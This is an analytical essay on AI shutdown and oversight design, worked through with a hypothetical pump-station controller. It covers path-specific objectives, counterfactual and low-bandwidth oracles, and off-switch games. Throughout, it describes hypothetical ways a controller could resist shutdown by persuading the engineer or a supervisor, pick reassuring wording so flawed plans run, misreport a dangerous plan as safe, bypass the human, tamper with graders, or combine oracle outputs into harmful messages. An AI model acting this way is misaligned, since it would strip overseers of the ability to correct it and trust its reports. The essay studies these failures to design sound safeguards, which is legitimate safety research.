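Suppose the controller receives 0.5 for correctly stating whether its plan passed the check. Inspectors judge the statement by repeating the check.

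| Situation and message | Without the accuracy score | With the accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found: silence | 3 | 3 |
| Flaw found: "the plan failed" | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| Flaw found: "the plan passed" | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Flaw found: argues, gives no result | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Plan sound: silence | 5 | 5 |
| Plan sound: "the plan passed" | 4.95 | 5.45 |

With the score, the controller reports the truth in both cases. Any score above 0.05 would be enough, because the 0.1 matters only on the half of nights when the plan is forecast to run. An ordinary maximiser would still need a score above 4.72.

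The controller could add an argument to its report, such as "The plan failed, but I recommend running it." This message earns the full accuracy score, and if the extra words take no effort, the objective ranks it equal to the plain report. The score also covers only the question the designers thought to ask, so a controller that earns points for stating the result of its check has no reason to mention the hospital's tank.

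The inspectors must recheck the plans that the engineer stopped as well as the ones that ran. If they could check a report only by running the plan, the score would depend on whether the engineer pressed the button, and the designers would have to remove that route too. A persuasive message could also raise the controller's score by changing the inspectors' beliefs if they read it before doing their check.

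Even inspectors who never see the message can reward the controller for the wrong behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which give what the agent considers most probable. It shows that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers might therefore help train honesty, but developers can base rewards only on what they can observe.

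One of their examples is an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or faulty. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in the training set. The agent could learn to judge whether code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both approaches score perfectly in training, but they give different labels to code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to see.

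Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training an agent with a fallible evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that is fully capable by the standard of the training reward will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't discriminate between equally capable agents may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. The second result shows that such a method can't guarantee an agent that gives its own answer, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail. It covers only methods that look at behaviour alone, so a method that examined the agent's internal workings might avoid the failure.

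The inspectors at the pump station might rely on a register that lists a corroded main as new. The controller may have good evidence of the corrosion from vibration in the pumps, but it would still score better by saying that the plan had passed, because the inspectors would pass it. Its objective would give it no reason to deceive the engineer about shutdown, yet it would tell the engineer that a dangerous plan was safe.

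### Facts on one route and rhetoric on another

A more ambitious design would let facts affect the engineer's decision and block only rhetoric. This looks easy on a diagram, where the designers draw one arrow from the message to the engineer's belief for factual content and another for wording and emphasis, then cut the second.

But a single sentence has both effects. "Thirty-eight of the forty joints are sound" and "two joints are failing" can describe the same main, and the engineer will probably react to them differently. The controller has to choose some wording to state the number, so the designers have to divide the change in the engineer's belief into a part they approve of and a part they don't.

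The designers could do this with a reference reader, an imaginary engineer who is rested and careful. Suppose the real engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the plan is flawed, and presses the button with a probability equal to that estimate. The controller has found a flaw but writes only, truthfully, that the same alarm has gone off four times this month and was false each time. The careful reader would lower the estimate to 40 per cent, but the real engineer, at the end of a long shift, lowers it to 20. The designers approve of the 10-point drop that the careful reader would also make, and disapprove of the further 20 points.

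An objective that counts only the approved part treats the message as lowering the chance of a press to 40 per cent, so the message is worth 0.6 × 5.9 = 3.54. Silence is worth 3, and reporting the flaw is worth 0 because the careful reader would certainly press the button. The controller therefore sends the message about false alarms and leaves out the flaw. Blocking rhetoric has reduced its gain over silence from 1.72 to 0.54, but the controller still has a reason to choose facts for their effect on the chance of a press.

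This follows from leaving the factual route in the objective. The designers wanted facts to be able to reach the engineer, but the controller gains by using any route that counts in its objective. They can avoid this by removing both routes from the objective and rewarding facts through the accuracy score, as above. The messages still change the engineer's real belief, but that change no longer counts in the controller's objective. The scoring rule then has to separate fact from rhetoric, and someone must decide whether "thirty-eight of the forty joints are sound" is a complete answer.

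Another option is to let the agent use every route and monitor its behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) compares path-specific objectives with shielding, which monitors an agent for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one. In two simple games, both methods stopped the agent from deceiving, and shielded agents tended to earn more reward. That may be because a path-specific objective excludes all the reward available along a route, including reward the agent could have earned harmlessly. Shielding needs a monitor that can recognise deception, and deception is easier to recognise in a small game than in a report full of true statements.

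### Who draws the diagram

The choice of reference reader can reverse the controller's behaviour. A different careful reader might know that this type of alarm often gives several false warnings before a real failure. The message about false alarms would then raise the reader's estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. The message's value to the controller would fall to 0.4 × 5.9 = 2.36, which is less than the value of silence, so the controller wouldn't send it. The diagram gives no basis for choosing between the two readers, though an account of what separates informing from manipulating might.

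Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice. They also note that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that beliefs are hard to observe. When an act has effects over several steps, experiments alone can't establish the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. At the pump station, designers would need to know what happens on a night that never occurs, when the controller argues but the engineer believes exactly what they would have believed without the argument.

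According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a causal diagram can come from a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure from data. In practice, the agent then acts on the assumptions in its diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that many causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This helps with modeling how the shutdown button is wired, but much less with predicting how a tired engineer will interpret what the agent says.

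The agent could also draw the diagram itself. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent constructs a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions, and revises it as it learns more. Outsiders can inspect the diagram, which is an advantage. But if the pump controller could revise its own diagram, it would also decide which of its sentences counted as persuasion. An error there would be hard for the engineer to notice, and if the controller gained from the error, the designers would again face the incentive they had tried to remove.

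Omitting a single arrow from the diagram can bring back the incentive to persuade. Suppose the designers hold the engineer's belief fixed but forget the night supervisor, who can cancel a shutdown. The controller has found a flaw and can send the supervisor its case for staying on, though sending it lowers the value of running by 0.1. The controller gains from sending it if the supervisor would then cancel more than about one shutdown in 59. The diagram correctly shows no incentive to persuade the engineer, but the controller then has an incentive to persuade the supervisor.

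Updates to the forecast can reopen the route through persuasion more slowly. If the designers update the forecast every month from the station's records, the controller's messages this month affect how often it predicts the engineer will press the button next month. A controller that plans only for tonight would ignore this effect, but one that plans for the year would have a reason to argue now, because a lower forecast later would raise the value of everything it does.

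An objective that ignores some effects can go wrong even when the diagram is right, because those effects are real. A reader of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* described an opponent who always matches the agent's choice, so that the agent always earns nothing. Because the objective ignores the agent's effect on the opponent, it values tossing a coin between the two choices at 0.5. Like a causally indifferent controller, a controller whose objective holds the engineer's belief fixed would not plan for a shutdown that its own report had made likely, at least until its next decision, when it could observe the new belief.

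### The effect that remains

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change the delicate state, but Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent may still affect it systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their method is therefore safe only if the state is also what they call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

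Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows what happens when the state is not stable. They simulated recommendation systems that chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users became more interested in whatever the systems showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as something the systems could try to influence. All three ways of forecasting the preferences slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But the preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the system chose articles at random, since any article made users more interested in its topic.

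An accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it kept showing people the same topics. An earlier method, which moved the systems between groups of users during training, slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end, because it also made the systems more accurate. Something similar could happen at the pump station. If the controller's reports are usually right, the engineer will come to rely on them, and small accidental differences in wording will matter more.

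Suppose the controller has found a flaw and can describe it accurately in two ways. It can report that the strain check failed by 4 per cent, in which case the engineer presses the button nine times in ten. Or it can report that eleven of the twelve checks passed and that strain was 4 per cent over the limit, in which case the engineer presses four times in ten. Both messages earn the accuracy score. An ordinary maximiser would choose the second because it makes the engineer less likely to press. The path-specific controller would choose whichever took less effort to send. If the reassuring message were shorter, the controller would send it every time, and 60 per cent of flawed plans would run. Nobody would have intended this, and a test for incentives would not detect a problem.

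The designers can't fix this by penalising the controller for influencing the engineer's decision, because an accurate report is supposed to influence it. Removing the incentive still helps, because the controller no longer searches for the wording most likely to persuade this engineer. Without that search, its errors need not all favour staying on, but they still could if it learned its style from, say, people who preferred confident and cheerful messages.

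Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. An engineer's beliefs about the pumps may be less stable, because an engineer alone on a night shift may hear about them only from the controller. Farquhar and colleagues also say that a single example can show instability, but that stability is hard to prove and is a matter of degree. Designers could test stability at the station by giving engineers several accurate versions of the same report and comparing how often each version leads them to press the button.

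## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

To apply a path-specific objective, the station's designers have to work out what would happen on a night when the controller speaks but the engineer's beliefs don't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose making such nights actually happen. In their proposal, which is for oracles (AI systems that can only answer questions), the designers hide a small share of an oracle's answers from everyone and reward only those.

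Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one answer would persuade people to release it, and it values release above any other outcome. If the designers reward answers that people have read, the oracle will give that answer. If they switch it off before anyone reads the answer and never reward it, it has no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to be accurate.

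### Rewarding the unread answers

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The engineer asks about something measurable, such as how many homes will lose water on a given day.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw decides. With a small probability, say one in a hundred, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
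4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the engineer read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the event, records what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain the design. The answer affects the world only when people read it and affects the reward only when nobody does, so it cannot affect the reward through its readers.

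Suppose the reward is the squared error with a minus sign, F is the number of homes that lose water and o is the oracle's answer. Write M and V for the average and the variance of F on days when the system hides the answer. Then

expected reward = −P(erasure) × (V + (M − o)²)

An answer that nobody reads can't change M or V, so the oracle controls only the last term, which is smallest when o = M. Its best answer is therefore the average outcome in a world where nobody reads the answer. This holds for any nonzero probability of erasure. It also holds for any "proper scoring rule", one that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they expect. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design doesn't need a reward, since a simple sequence predictor can also make such forecasts.

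The oracle must not be able to guess the draw. If it knew that the engineer was about to read an answer, every answer would earn zero reward, and it would have no reason to prefer the truth to a lie. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes this approach as training a system on a random subset of its answers, chosen after it has given them. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) quotes Paul Christiano, who concludes that if a learner can't predict the choice and behaves well on the training answers, it must also behave well on the others.

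### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the pumps are going to stop at noon. If nobody gets a forecast, 1,000 homes will lose water. The engineer will open a bypass after reading any forecast, which normally reduces the number to an average of 200 (100 or 300 with equal probability, depending on how fast the crew works). But a forecast of 5,000 would also reach the residents. They would fill their baths, the tanks would empty, and a district of exactly 5,000 homes would run dry.

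An ordinary oracle earns its reward on answers that people read. The table shows the average squared error under each design.

| Forecast | Homes that lose water once people read it | Error for the ordinary oracle | Error for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 or 300 | 650,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 or 300 | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 16,000,000 |

The ordinary oracle scores best by forecasting 5,000, which is accurate only because the forecast causes the shortage. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 1,000. That forecast is wrong when the engineer acts on it, but the designers don't score the oracle on days when the engineer reads its answer. An ordinary oracle scores badly whenever a warning works, because the warning prevents what it predicted.

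Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that firms and governments planned around. The concern with an oracle is how it chooses among forecasts that would each come true if it made them. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle scored on accuracy gains from making the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

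An ordinary oracle may not even report a probability that is accurate once reported. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when forecasts influence outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast generally differs from the probability the forecaster expects after making it. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each match the resulting probability of a run. But under squared-error scoring, the highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95 per cent likely. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to one that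 matches the resulting probability. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. If the oracle published a forecast, a company instead earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. An ordinary oracle could have scored perfectly on that company by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would have made it true. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero on the published ones, as the design implies.

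People can also conform to a forecast that has no basis. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one. The closed box holds a prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. The AI gave each player the same prediction every round, whatever the player did, and players who got different predictions diverged in their choices over the rounds. The researchers see this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the prediction also determined what was in the box, so the players may simply have learned which choice paid.

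### What the engineer can ask about a shutdown

The counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer and gets no reward afterwards, so it has no reason to argue for staying on. If the station keeps one alongside the pump controller, the engineer can ask it what will happen if the pumps stop at noon. An exaggerated answer might save the controller from a shutdown, but it would lower the oracle's score on days when its answer is hidden and gain it nothing on other days.

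However, the oracle's answer to this question is useful only if the station actually stops the pumps on some hidden days. If the station never stops them after an erasure, the oracle's reward doesn't depend on its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where an oracle gives useful information about whether a treatment works only if somebody gives the treatment after an erasure and records the result.

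The oracle also can't say anything unless someone asks, whereas the pump controller would withhold some warnings under utility indifference because sending them gained it nothing. Designers can reduce this problem with a program that asks the oracle a fixed list of questions every hour, but the list would cover only the hazards they had thought of.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a type of question that helps a little. The oracle names the most likely item on a list and states its probability, and its expected score rises with that probability. Suppose the oracle is asked which building on the water network will run dry. If the expected score for naming a building with probability p is p², then naming a hospital that is 90 per cent likely to run dry scores 0.81 on average, and naming a school that is 60 per cent likely scores 0.36. The oracle names the hospital, even if nobody had thought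 to ask about it. But it would also name a car wash at 80 per cent over a hospital at 30 per cent, because the score doesn't depend on how much harm running dry would cause.

The oracle forecasts a world in which nobody has acted on its answer. An engineer deciding how many water tankers to order needs to know that 200 homes will still lose water after the bypass opens, but the oracle answers 1,000. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once somebody has read the answer, it "describes the wrong world". He thinks influence isn't the problem, since people consult oracles to act on the answers. He proposes having the oracle report a set of values, so that it doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

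The fixed rule for building the set starts with the outcome if the oracle gives no answer, which at the pump station is 1,000. It then repeatedly adds whatever would happen if the oracle announced any part of the set so far. Announcing 1,000 leads the engineer to open the bypass, which adds 200. Announcing 200, or both numbers, leads to 200 again, so the set is complete at 200 and 1,000. The forecast of 5,000 never enters the set because none of these announcements produces it. The set contains the two numbers the engineer needs, but it doesn't show which goes with the bypass. The method depends on estimates of how people would react to announcements that the oracle never makes, and Heitzig leaves open how to get those estimates.

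A simpler remedy is to ask a narrower question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a forecast can't affect its own accuracy if it is conditional on something that accounts for all of its influence. The engineer could ask how many homes will lose water if the pumps stop at noon and the bypass is open, then ask again with the bypass closed. The oracle would answer 200 and 1,000, provided the station tries both arrangements on hidden days. This works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the bypass. If residents might hear the forecast and fill their baths, the question also has to specify whether they do so.

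An automatic system can't record the correct answer to "Should we switch you off?" When the oracle's answer is erased, the engineer decides without it, and the system can record what follows from that decision but not what would have followed from the opposite one. The designers could instead ask whether the engineer will regret the decision a week later. The oracle would then predict the opinion of an engineer who never saw its answer, and that opinion may be wrong for the same reasons as the decision.

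### Few scores and hidden harm

If the system hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions, or 137 years at one question a night. The designers could hide answers more often, but then people would lose more of the information they asked for. When the pumps stop, 800 more homes lose water if nobody has read the forecast than if the engineer has. Averaged over the days when the pumps stop, that is 8 homes per question if the system hides one answer in a hundred, and 80 if it hides one in ten. Few engineers would agree to randomly hide a warning about a hospital, so questions about serious harm are the hardest to score.

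Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not use erasures. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of its answers never feed back into training. Separate code would choose its questions and withhold any answer whose release the predictor rated too likely to cause harm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They set aside honest mistakes and human misuse, and for preparing the data they give only a list of requirements.

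Rubi and Johannes note that past records never show the oracle's own forecast changing an outcome. An oracle trained only on these records could therefore learn to forecast either the world with its answer in it or the world without it. Erasures settle which one the counterfactual oracle forecasts, which is a reason to use them despite their drawbacks.

The engineer also has no simple way to check an answer after reading it. If the oracle predicts that 1,000 homes will lose water, and only 200 do after the engineer opens the bypass, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened had nobody read it, or it may have been five times too high. Only the record of hidden answers can show which. The station could publish that record after the answers are scored, but it would contain few cases that resemble any particular shutdown.

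A good record doesn't show what the oracle is aiming at either. Commenters on Dai's post discuss two kinds of system that would perform identically in training. One reduces the difference between its answer and what happened. The other reduces the number that the grading computer records, and would tamper with the computer if it could. Dai lists further dangers, including an oracle that expects a hostile group to seize control of its training signal and gives answers that favour the group. He calls Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. His objections concern whether training would produce an oracle that maximises the reward, so they don't affect the proof, which is about an oracle that does.

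### When somebody else's answer gets through

The proof requires that nobody learns the answer from any source after an erasure. Suppose that whenever the screen stays blank, the engineer asks a second oracle the same question and then opens the bypass. Only 200 homes lose water on those days, so 200 becomes the first oracle's best answer. On an ordinary day, the engineer reads "200", decides the bypass isn't worth opening, and 1,000 homes lose water. If the engineer consulted the second oracle after only half of the erasures, the first oracle's best answer would be 600. A blank screen alone could have the same effect if it made the engineer nervous enough to open the bypass.

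Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. This rule may be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want every answer and to ask again in different words. The answers to these related questions would then reveal information about the hidden answer.

Oracles that belong to different organisations can undermine one another without anyone breaking a rule. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, two AI companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but people do read the other's. The two can settle only on a forecast that would come true if published, which the design was meant to avoid. A commenter on Dai's post had raised the same problem and mentioned a possible safeguard, in which everyone uses the same random draw so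 that all the oracles' answers are withheld together. This might be feasible for a city's water supply, but it seems unlikely in a market where rival firms keep their forecasting systems secret.

An oracle's answer to one question can also affect its score on the next. Tonight's answer gets no score if the engineer reads it, but it could still make tomorrow easier to predict, for example by persuading the city council to run the pumps at the same rate every day. An oracle that cared about tomorrow's score would have a reason to give such an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle cares only about the present question. Whether training produces that kind of oracle depends on the method. One commenter imagined a method that scrambles a model completely whenever it fails a question and leaves it alone otherwise. If run for long enough, this method would favour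 models whose behaviour today helps them to succeed later. Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that most methods now in use don't work this way, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to make a short-sighted oracle more likely.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that could do harm. Because the designers can score every answer, they get results much sooner than with erasures. Safety depends on the list, because the oracle may still choose an answer for its effect on the outcome.

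The choice of question therefore matters more. Suppose tonight's plan is flawed. The engineer will stop the pumps if the oracle's answer points to trouble or a shutdown, and will otherwise leave them on.

| Question | The oracle says yes | The oracle says no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plan fail its check? | Correct | Wrong |
| Will a main burst tonight? | The pumps stop and no main bursts, so wrong | The plan runs and a main bursts, so wrong |
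| Will the engineer stop the pumps tonight? | The engineer stops them, so correct | The engineer leaves them on, so correct |

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The question about the check meets this condition. The question about the burst main has no correct answer, because the engineer will respond to either reply by doing something that makes it false. With the last question, the oracle decides whether the pumps run, and its score gives it no reason to prefer either decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask.

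A short list also limits how much the engineer learns. A "yes" to the first question would justify stopping the pumps but wouldn't reveal which joint is weak. Identifying one of 1,024 joints would take ten bits. If the designers trusted only messages of five bits or fewer, they might ask two oracles for half of the joint's number each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could combine harmless-looking halves into a harmful message. The engineer could instead ask which of 32 districts contains the weak joint, send a crew to confirm it, score that answer, and only then ask about the joints within the district. There may not be time for this if an alarm is already sounding.

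## The view that objections are evidence the overseer should want

One approach gives the controller the objective of achieving whatever the engineer wants. The controller doesn't know exactly what that is, so it can learn from the engineer's decisions, and it benefits when the engineer decides well. Because the two share a goal but have different information, an objection to shutdown is a way of sharing information before the decision. By contrast, an oracle can answer only the questions people ask it, and most of the other designs make the controller indifferent to the engineer's decision.

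### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, such as running tonight's pumping plan, and it moves first. In the table, U is the action's value to the human.

| Robot's move | Human presses the off-switch | Human lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking, bypassing the switch | U | U |
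| Announce the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U. The robot knows only how probable each value of U is, but it aims for the outcome that is best for the human.

Suppose tonight's plan sends a lot of water through an old main, and the controller doesn't know how much the engineer minds the strain. The plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the engineer. Running it without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the controller announces the plan and waits, the engineer allows it only when it is worth 10, so waiting has an expected value of 5.

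Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain is the smaller of the expected harm from acting without asking (here 3) and the expected benefit lost by switching itself off (here 5). A confident robot gains less. If the controller is 99 per cent sure the plan is worth 10, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 9.84.

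The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's choice. The controller would learn nothing about the plan from a lightning strike that cut the power, so it would have reason to guard against lightning but not against the engineer.

The result requires a human who judges well and a robot that is unsure of U. A robot that is certain of U should wait for the human only if the human never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch.

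### Speaking for a shared payoff

The human in this game already knows what the action is worth, so the robot has no useful information to add once it has announced the action. Speech matters when the controller has information that the engineer lacks, such as the result of its check on the plan.

The earlier example of silence, reports and advocacy can show this if we give the controller the engineer's payoffs, which are 10 for running a sound plan, −6 for running a flawed one and 0 for shutdown. The engineer responds to each kind of message as before, and speaking still lowers the value of running by 0.1. For now, the controller can't run the plan without the engineer's permission.

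| Choice | Before the check | Flaw found | Plan found sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| Report | 4.95 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Advocacy | 1.52 | −4.88 | 7.92 |

The controller reports in every case, even when it has already found a flaw and the report is certain to get it shut down. The utility-indifferent and neutral controllers would not report that flaw. The controller also objects when the engineer is about to stop a sound plan, and gives up some value to do so. The objection would count as manipulation under Soares and colleagues' definition, but the engineer would want to receive it.

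On this view, designers don't need a separate penalty for slanted arguments, because a controller that persuades the engineer to run a flawed plan lowers its own payoff. This is the view's main attraction, but it depends on the controller's payoff being the same as the engineer's.

### When each side knows something different

In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine still share a payoff, but each may see only part of the situation. In their main example, an AI assistant has code to delete files on a person's computer. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code, ask the person first, or abandon the task for a payoff of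 0.

| Version on the computer | Code is for 1.0 | Code is for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide from the version alone. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The best joint policy has a payoff of 7/4. Under it, the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, and the person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. So the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though they want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly.

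Under this policy, asking is itself a signal, because a person who knows the policy can tell from the question that the code is for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication, and it explains some odd results. In a variant with three versions, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person can see the full number, under the best policy the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the better-informed person is asked less often.

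Garber and colleagues also consider a person who infers nothing from being asked by the assistant. Giving this person more information can lower the shared payoff, so an assistant with the same goals could have an incentive to keep them less informed. A shared payoff therefore isn't enough to guarantee that the assistant will be forthcoming.

### Messages that cost nothing

Garber and colleagues next let the two sides exchange messages before acting, so the assistant doesn't have to signal through its actions. Sending a message doesn't itself affect the payoff. In the file game, the assistant only needs to say which version the code is for. The person can then make the right decision in all four cases, the average payoff rises to 2, and the assistant can always ask.

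They prove a general version of this. If the machine can send at least as many different messages as there are things it might observe, at least one optimal joint policy has the machine always defer to the human. This is strong formal support for letting the controller object, because a controller that can tell the engineer everything it sees doesn't need to act alone on its private knowledge.

Adding messages can never lower the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce deference. For example, suppose the controller's check finds a fault in the east main on 5 per cent of nights, a fault in the west main on another 5 per cent, and no fault on the other 90 per cent. The engineer knows where the repair crews are and whether there is a large fire. The four situations in the table are equally likely, and the figures are payoffs for running the plan, multiplied by the probability of each check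 result.

| What only the engineer knows | Fault in east main | Fault in west main | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew at the east main | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Crew at the west main | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| No crew out | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Large fire, water needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This adapts Garber and colleagues' example, raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5. With the original payoff, always waiting would do equally well when the controller has two messages.

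| Messages available | Best joint policy | Nights the controller waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, so it carries no information | Wait; the engineer allows the plan only during a fire | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | Name the faulty main and wait; if there is no fault, run without asking | 10% | 9.875 |
| Three | Report the result and wait | 100% | 10.375 |

With two messages, the controller can send "east" or "west" but has no message for "no fault", so it signals that by going ahead. It could instead always wait, and send "west" both when the west main has a fault and when there is no fault. Requiring the controller to wait would therefore reduce the average payoff by only 0.125, to 9.75.

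Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. A controller that writes in plain English will rarely run out of possible messages, but an engineer on a night shift can read only a limited number. The result about full communication also assumes that the engineer understands the messages, believes them and knows the controller's policy. If two messages would lead the engineer to the same decision, the shared payoff gives the controller no reason to prefer one, as with the neutral controller's ties.

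### When the answer repeats the argument

In the off-switch game, the controller waits because the engineer's choice is evidence about the plan. An argument from the controller can weaken that evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) provides a way to calculate the effect, because it lets the human's reliability differ between good plans and bad ones.

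Suppose the engineer's own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, whether a plan is sound or flawed. With payoffs of 10 and −6, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.4, compared with 2 for acting without asking. Now suppose the controller makes the same argument for running the plan whether it is sound or flawed. With probability q, the engineer follows the argument. Otherwise the engineer uses their own judgement.

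| q | Allows a sound plan | Allows a flawed plan | Weight of permission | Weight of a shutdown | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for the plan | 4 to 1 against | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 1.07 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against | 2.14 |

If the controller starts with even odds that the plan is sound, permission raises the probability to 80 per cent when q is 0, but only to 60 per cent when q is 0.5 and 52 per cent when it is 0.9. A shutdown lowers it to 20 per cent in every case. An engineer who stops the pumps despite the argument must have used their own judgement, so a shutdown order after an objection deserves as much weight as one without it. But the engineer gives fewer such orders as q rises, stopping half of plans when q is 0, a quarter when it is 0.5 and one in twenty when it is 0.9.

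Waiting is still better than acting without asking, but the advantage shrinks from 1.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.14. The off-switch game assumes that asking the human does not lower the payoff, and Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that its main results need this assumption. If asking the engineer lowered the payoff by 0.2, the controller would stop asking once q exceeded about 0.86. A very persuasive controller has little reason to ask because it can expect the answer to be yes.

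A controller that shared the engineer's payoff and knew q would not argue in this way, because silence is worth more (3.4 against 2.7 when q is 0.5). But a controller could misjudge how independent the engineer's answer is. Suppose its check is right 90 per cent of the time and finds the plan sound, so the odds are 9 to 1 in the plan's favour. It recommends the plan, and the engineer, who follows its recommendations half the time, allows the plan. The permission should raise the odds to 13.5 to 1. If the controller gave the permission the full 4 to 1 weight of an independent answer, it would put the odds at 36 to 1 and estimate the chance of a flaw at 2.7 per cent instead of 6.9 per cent.

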